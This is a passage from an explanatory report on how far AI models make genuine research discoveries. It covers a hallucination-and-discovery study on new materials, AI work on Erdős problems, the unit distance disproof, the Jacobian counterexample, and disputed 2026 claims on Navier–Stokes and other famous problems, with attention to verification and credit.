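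Datasets with more monofacts usually have more variety, which could also explain the rise in discoveries. To hold variety constant, they built materials datasets that always had 10,000 examples from 5,000 sets of elements. At one extreme, every set of elements appeared twice. At the other, 4,000 appeared once and the remaining 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still rose with the share of monofacts. Letting the model reason for longer raised its scores without changing the trend. When the model trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, the trend disappeared, and the model's calibration error grew with the share of monofacts, as the theory predicts.

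Adding DNA examples with many monofacts to the materials training data slightly improved results on materials. But a model trained only on DNA did poorly on materials, whatever the share of monofacts in its training data.

The date control in the materials task is good but imperfect, because a compound can appear in journals long before it enters a database. But before any of this training, both models assigned lower probability to the new materials than to the old ones, and 72% of the new ones combined elements in a way not found in the training set. Claude Opus 5, which wrote the reasoning examples, dates from July 2026 and may have known of the test materials. However, it wrote only about training materials, and the trend was present before its examples were added.

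A helper who knows the answer can easily give it away. In a side experiment, the researchers showed Opus 5 the correct formula and had it write reasoning for the test materials. Putting half of that reasoning in the prompt doubled gpt-oss-20b's success rate to 56%, and including all of it raised the rate to 97%.

The experiments support the link between monofacts and discoveries better than they support the theory behind it. According to the theory, monofacts help because they make a calibrated model produce more unseen statements, so discoveries and falsehoods should rise together. They did on held-out materials from the 2024 copy of the database. On the newer materials, between 98% and 99% of the model's answers were unseen formulas regardless of the share of monofacts, so the number of unseen formulas could barely rise. Instead, a larger part of them were correct when there were more monofacts.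 Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between old and new materials, which their theorems don't cover. The model may have learned more general chemistry when it had fewer chances to see the same elements twice.

The discoveries are modest, because the prompt names the elements and the model only has to find the right proportions. Given only the elements, it still succeeded 14% of the time in 16 attempts. No chemists attempted the task, so the result can't be compared with the best human expert's. Most of these answers are probably recombination, since they follow patterns that a chemist with the 2024 database could apply. The scoring may also miss some successes, because it would have marked a different formula wrong even if it met all the requirements.

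## How new AI results on open research problems are

A correct solution to an open research problem meets the strictest standard because it adds something that nobody had written down. This holds only if the problem really was open, and mathematicians have learned, with some embarrassment, that supposedly open problems had often already been solved.

### Solutions that already existed

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Many are so obscure that a solution could sit in a journal for decades without anyone connecting it to Erdős.

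In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI first described this as literature search, but Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that Weil deleted the post after Bloom objected.

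This was retrieval, but it was useful. Some of the papers that models find never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini solved problem 1089 by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author had unknowingly settled the question. A program has to recognize the same mathematics in different words to make that match.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake by two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős problem 333 as possibly the first that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

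Users of the site now look for earlier proofs whenever someone posts a solution, and the mathematician Terence Tao started a public page to record what AI contributed to each problem. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers. A failed search can't prove that no earlier solution exists, so any judgment that a result is new is provisional, though it becomes more reliable as more specialists search.

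### Problems that were open

In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody has found an earlier proof, so the answer was new, but it recombined known methods. Tao noted that people had proved similar results in similar ways. Few people had tried to solve the problem, because Erdős had misstated it and mathematicians had reconstructed the version he probably intended only a few months before.

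Counts of such successes can also be too high. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were separate formal statements from seven problems, and that only four of those seven were unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the agent had settled only a variant.

ChatGPT's work on Problem 1196 impressed specialists more. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier attempts began by translating it into probability theory. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that ChatGPT kept the problem in its original terms and found an approach that surprised experts and that Tao thinks implicitly links whole numbers with probability.

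### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's favourite conjectures. It concerns the unit distance problem, from 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid to get many such pairs. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of exactly √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Replacing 65 with larger, well-chosen numbers gives each point more neighbours at distance 1, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

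The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1, for a fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In one explicit version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value disproves the conjecture.

The grid points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Erdős had kept this number system fixed and used more primes, whereas the model kept the set of primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Most of the ideas had already been published. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such sequences, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Letting the number systems grow without limit was new for this problem.

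Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains why people might have given up before reaching that step. The natural version of Erdős's construction gives exactly his old bound in any single larger number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary".

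The earlier test for telling recombination from extrapolation was how long a competent person would need. Here, that depends on what the person knows at the start. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the right experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, and mathematicians who were given only the problem had failed to solve it for 80 years. The model's contribution was largely to choose what to try and persist with it.

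### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Announcements of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, therefore worked with Bloom on a controlled test, introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026). Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions he judged would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

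A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in all. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures resolved none of them.

| Problem | Question, in simplified form | Outcome | Successful attempts |
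|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, must the largest be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if its finite parts are all very nearly two-colourable, however strictly one defines "nearly"? | No | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Must the sums of pairs from a large set of numbers involve many different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
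| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Can a certain growth rate in network theory have any rational exponent from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The proof for problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, is short enough to outline. Take a network with n points and m links. There are 2m(n − 1)! ways to list the points in order and then pick a later point that is linked to the first. The hard part, which Astra proved by induction, is that there are at most (k − 2)n! ways if the network lacks some tree with k points. In that case, 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any network with more links than that must contain every tree with k points.

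Bloom calls this proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Specialists can follow it quickly, but they had missed it for over 60 years. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects experts will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

The test may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages long, but one complete Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly to derive an older theorem that the paper could cite. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines that assumes two published results without proving them.

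### A formula for gluons

Physics has a case in which the division of labour between people and a model is unusually clear. Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together, and a scattering amplitude is a quantity from which physicists calculate how likely a given collision is. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. In February 2026 OpenAI and physicists from several universities reported that these amplitudes are not zero under a special condition on the particles' directions. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), an account by a competitor of OpenAI, sets out who did what:

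1. The physicists chose the problem and the special condition, building on earlier work by Edward Witten and others.
2. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons. The expressions quickly became enormous.
3. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and conjectured a single formula for any number of gluons.
4. Another version of GPT-5.2, set up to work for longer, derived the same formula independently and wrote a proof in about 12 hours.
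5. The researchers checked the formula against a standard rule for building larger amplitudes from smaller ones, and against a known law for what happens when a gluon's energy approaches zero.

A simpler sum shows how steps 2 to 5 fit together. The totals 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are 1, 4 and 9, which suggests that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the formula holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. The pattern may be hard to spot, but it is much easier to check against the rule for the next case.

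The model found a formula that its human collaborators had not, so on that step it did better than its supervisors and went beyond the literature. The result still counts as recombination in the sense used here, because the model worked from expressions its collaborators had supplied, though they had failed to simplify them. Anthropic adds that the main physical result is the nonzero amplitude, which the physicists had identified.

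### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first.

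In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited Claude Fable 5 with work that led to it. The counterexample is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can check the determinant, and checking the three points takes only arithmetic. Mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz separately confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof checker, and extended it to every higher dimension in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

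This result is the most firmly verified of those here, but checking the map does not show how the model found it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude about the conjecture two days later, and it replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Its training text would have led it to say that, as with Cunningham's imagined model and the position of Venus.

### Navier–Stokes and the claims that followed

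The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under these equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that such motion can break down. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and the speed of a shrinking vortex grows without limit in finite time.

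About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the solution together and finished 88 hours after the first copies started. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, gave them the system's own solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and passed useful ideas between groups. Because the groups had so many sources and exchanged so much, the origin of an idea is much harder to trace than in the unit distance proof.

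Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had meanwhile solved another version of the problem without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over their unpublished research. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, but concedes it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

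GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, and the code passed Lean's check. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think any person had fully verified the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two solutions.

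In October OpenAI claimed three scientific results, which UA.News describes in *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports on the review of one of them, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. In November Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Alpöge credits Claude with key steps in the Riemann proof and admits that he doesn't yet fully understand them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that the code states the right problem. The same paper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists had certified the Riemann proof.

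| Claim | Outside checks by late November 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Lean accepts the code; Hansen's team thinks it contains a solution | A full human reading; a paper that matches the code |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically (OpenAI) | Five physicists accept that the Lean code addresses the right problem | The 1,147-page written proof, still unpublished; the other half of the prize problem |
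| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the speed of algorithms, is false (OpenAI) | Lean proof published; a group that includes two of the hypothesis's originators agreed to review it | The group's verdict |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a thin needle, holds in every dimension (OpenAI) | Written proof released for experts to study | A reported verdict |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Reports conflict | An explanation that people can follow |
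| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Claude) | None reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 2026. The count is weak evidence of novelty, because somebody has to check each proof and search for earlier ones, as users did with problem 333.

### Checking is easier than finding

Mathematics is a good field for going beyond one's supervisors, because a supervisor can verify a proof they could never have found. A student can confirm the Jacobian counterexample, which no mathematician had found since 1939. Lean, a proof checker, can verify arguments too long for anyone to check by hand. Wrong answers then waste only computing time, so a model can still be useful if it produces many falsehoods alongside its discoveries, as Uzunoglu and colleagues expect.

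False solutions from models are a serious burden when there is no reliable checker. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that a model offers a confident solution 90% of the time. Daniel Litt looked through many of the attempts and thought most of them were bogus.

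Even Lean certifies only that the code proves the statement at its head. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem, which is easy for a statement about whole numbers and harder for one about quantum fields. A Lean check also doesn't show who came up with the idea behind a proof. OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten First Proof problems, but in its prompt for one of them it recommended a specific technique. A model that follows such a hint may be carrying out its supervisor's plan.

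Credit is also hard to assign in biology, which has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, and a group in Copenhagen said it had shared its own findings with Claude. Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzymes work as described, but determining how much Claude added would require a record of what the group told it and when. If the group's messages contained the central idea, Claude retrieved it from its prompt. The case would be closer to the gluon result if the messages contained only observations and Claude drew a conclusion from them that the group had not.

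### Search and recombination, or something more

Sceptics explain these successes as search through known methods. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributed AI's success to "very mature theories and textbooks" in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Earlier that year, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The Yang–Mills proof fits this reading because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

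People often reply that much human research also recombines existing methods. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Litt gives examples of well-known conjectures that people settled with short, clever arguments. The mathematician Timothy Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, if a person had written it. This shows that recombination can be first-rate research, but it leaves open whether models can also do the rarer kind, in which someone invents new tools.

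Gowers suggests a way to measure the difference. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints from which she could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and she then needs time t, the proof's difficulty is roughly

2^k + t,

because without hints she would have to try all 2^k possible ones. Ten bits allow about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits about a trillion. A surprising hint should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, but to someone who gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false, it is worth −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits.

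Gowers guesses that fairly short hints would be enough to find the unit distance proof, such as generalizing Erdős's grid and letting the number systems grow. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof about a related problem would need much longer hints, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. A run of AI proofs like Guth and Katz's would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view. Gowers expects that AI will soon solve problems that people will find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

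How often a model fails also matters. If it solves one problem in a thousand after trying every standard technique, search is enough to explain the success. Astra solved problem 126 in all four attempts, using what seem to be three distinct arguments, which is harder to explain by luck. But the arguments are elementary and fairly short, so they may not have needed long hints.

Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, thinks the model's written reasoning shows that it probably drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A more direct experiment would be to train a comparable model without those papers and everything that cites them, and see whether it rebuilds the missing theory. Nobody has reported doing this with a frontier-scale model. Testing the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems would also help settle where the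 ability came from.

In all these tests, people give the model a question. Litt writes that in his research, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. OpenAI's agents presumably had to find such intermediate statements in their work on Navier–Stokes, but people had set the goal. It would be a stronger sign of originality if a model posed a question or defined a concept that mathematicians then chose to work on.
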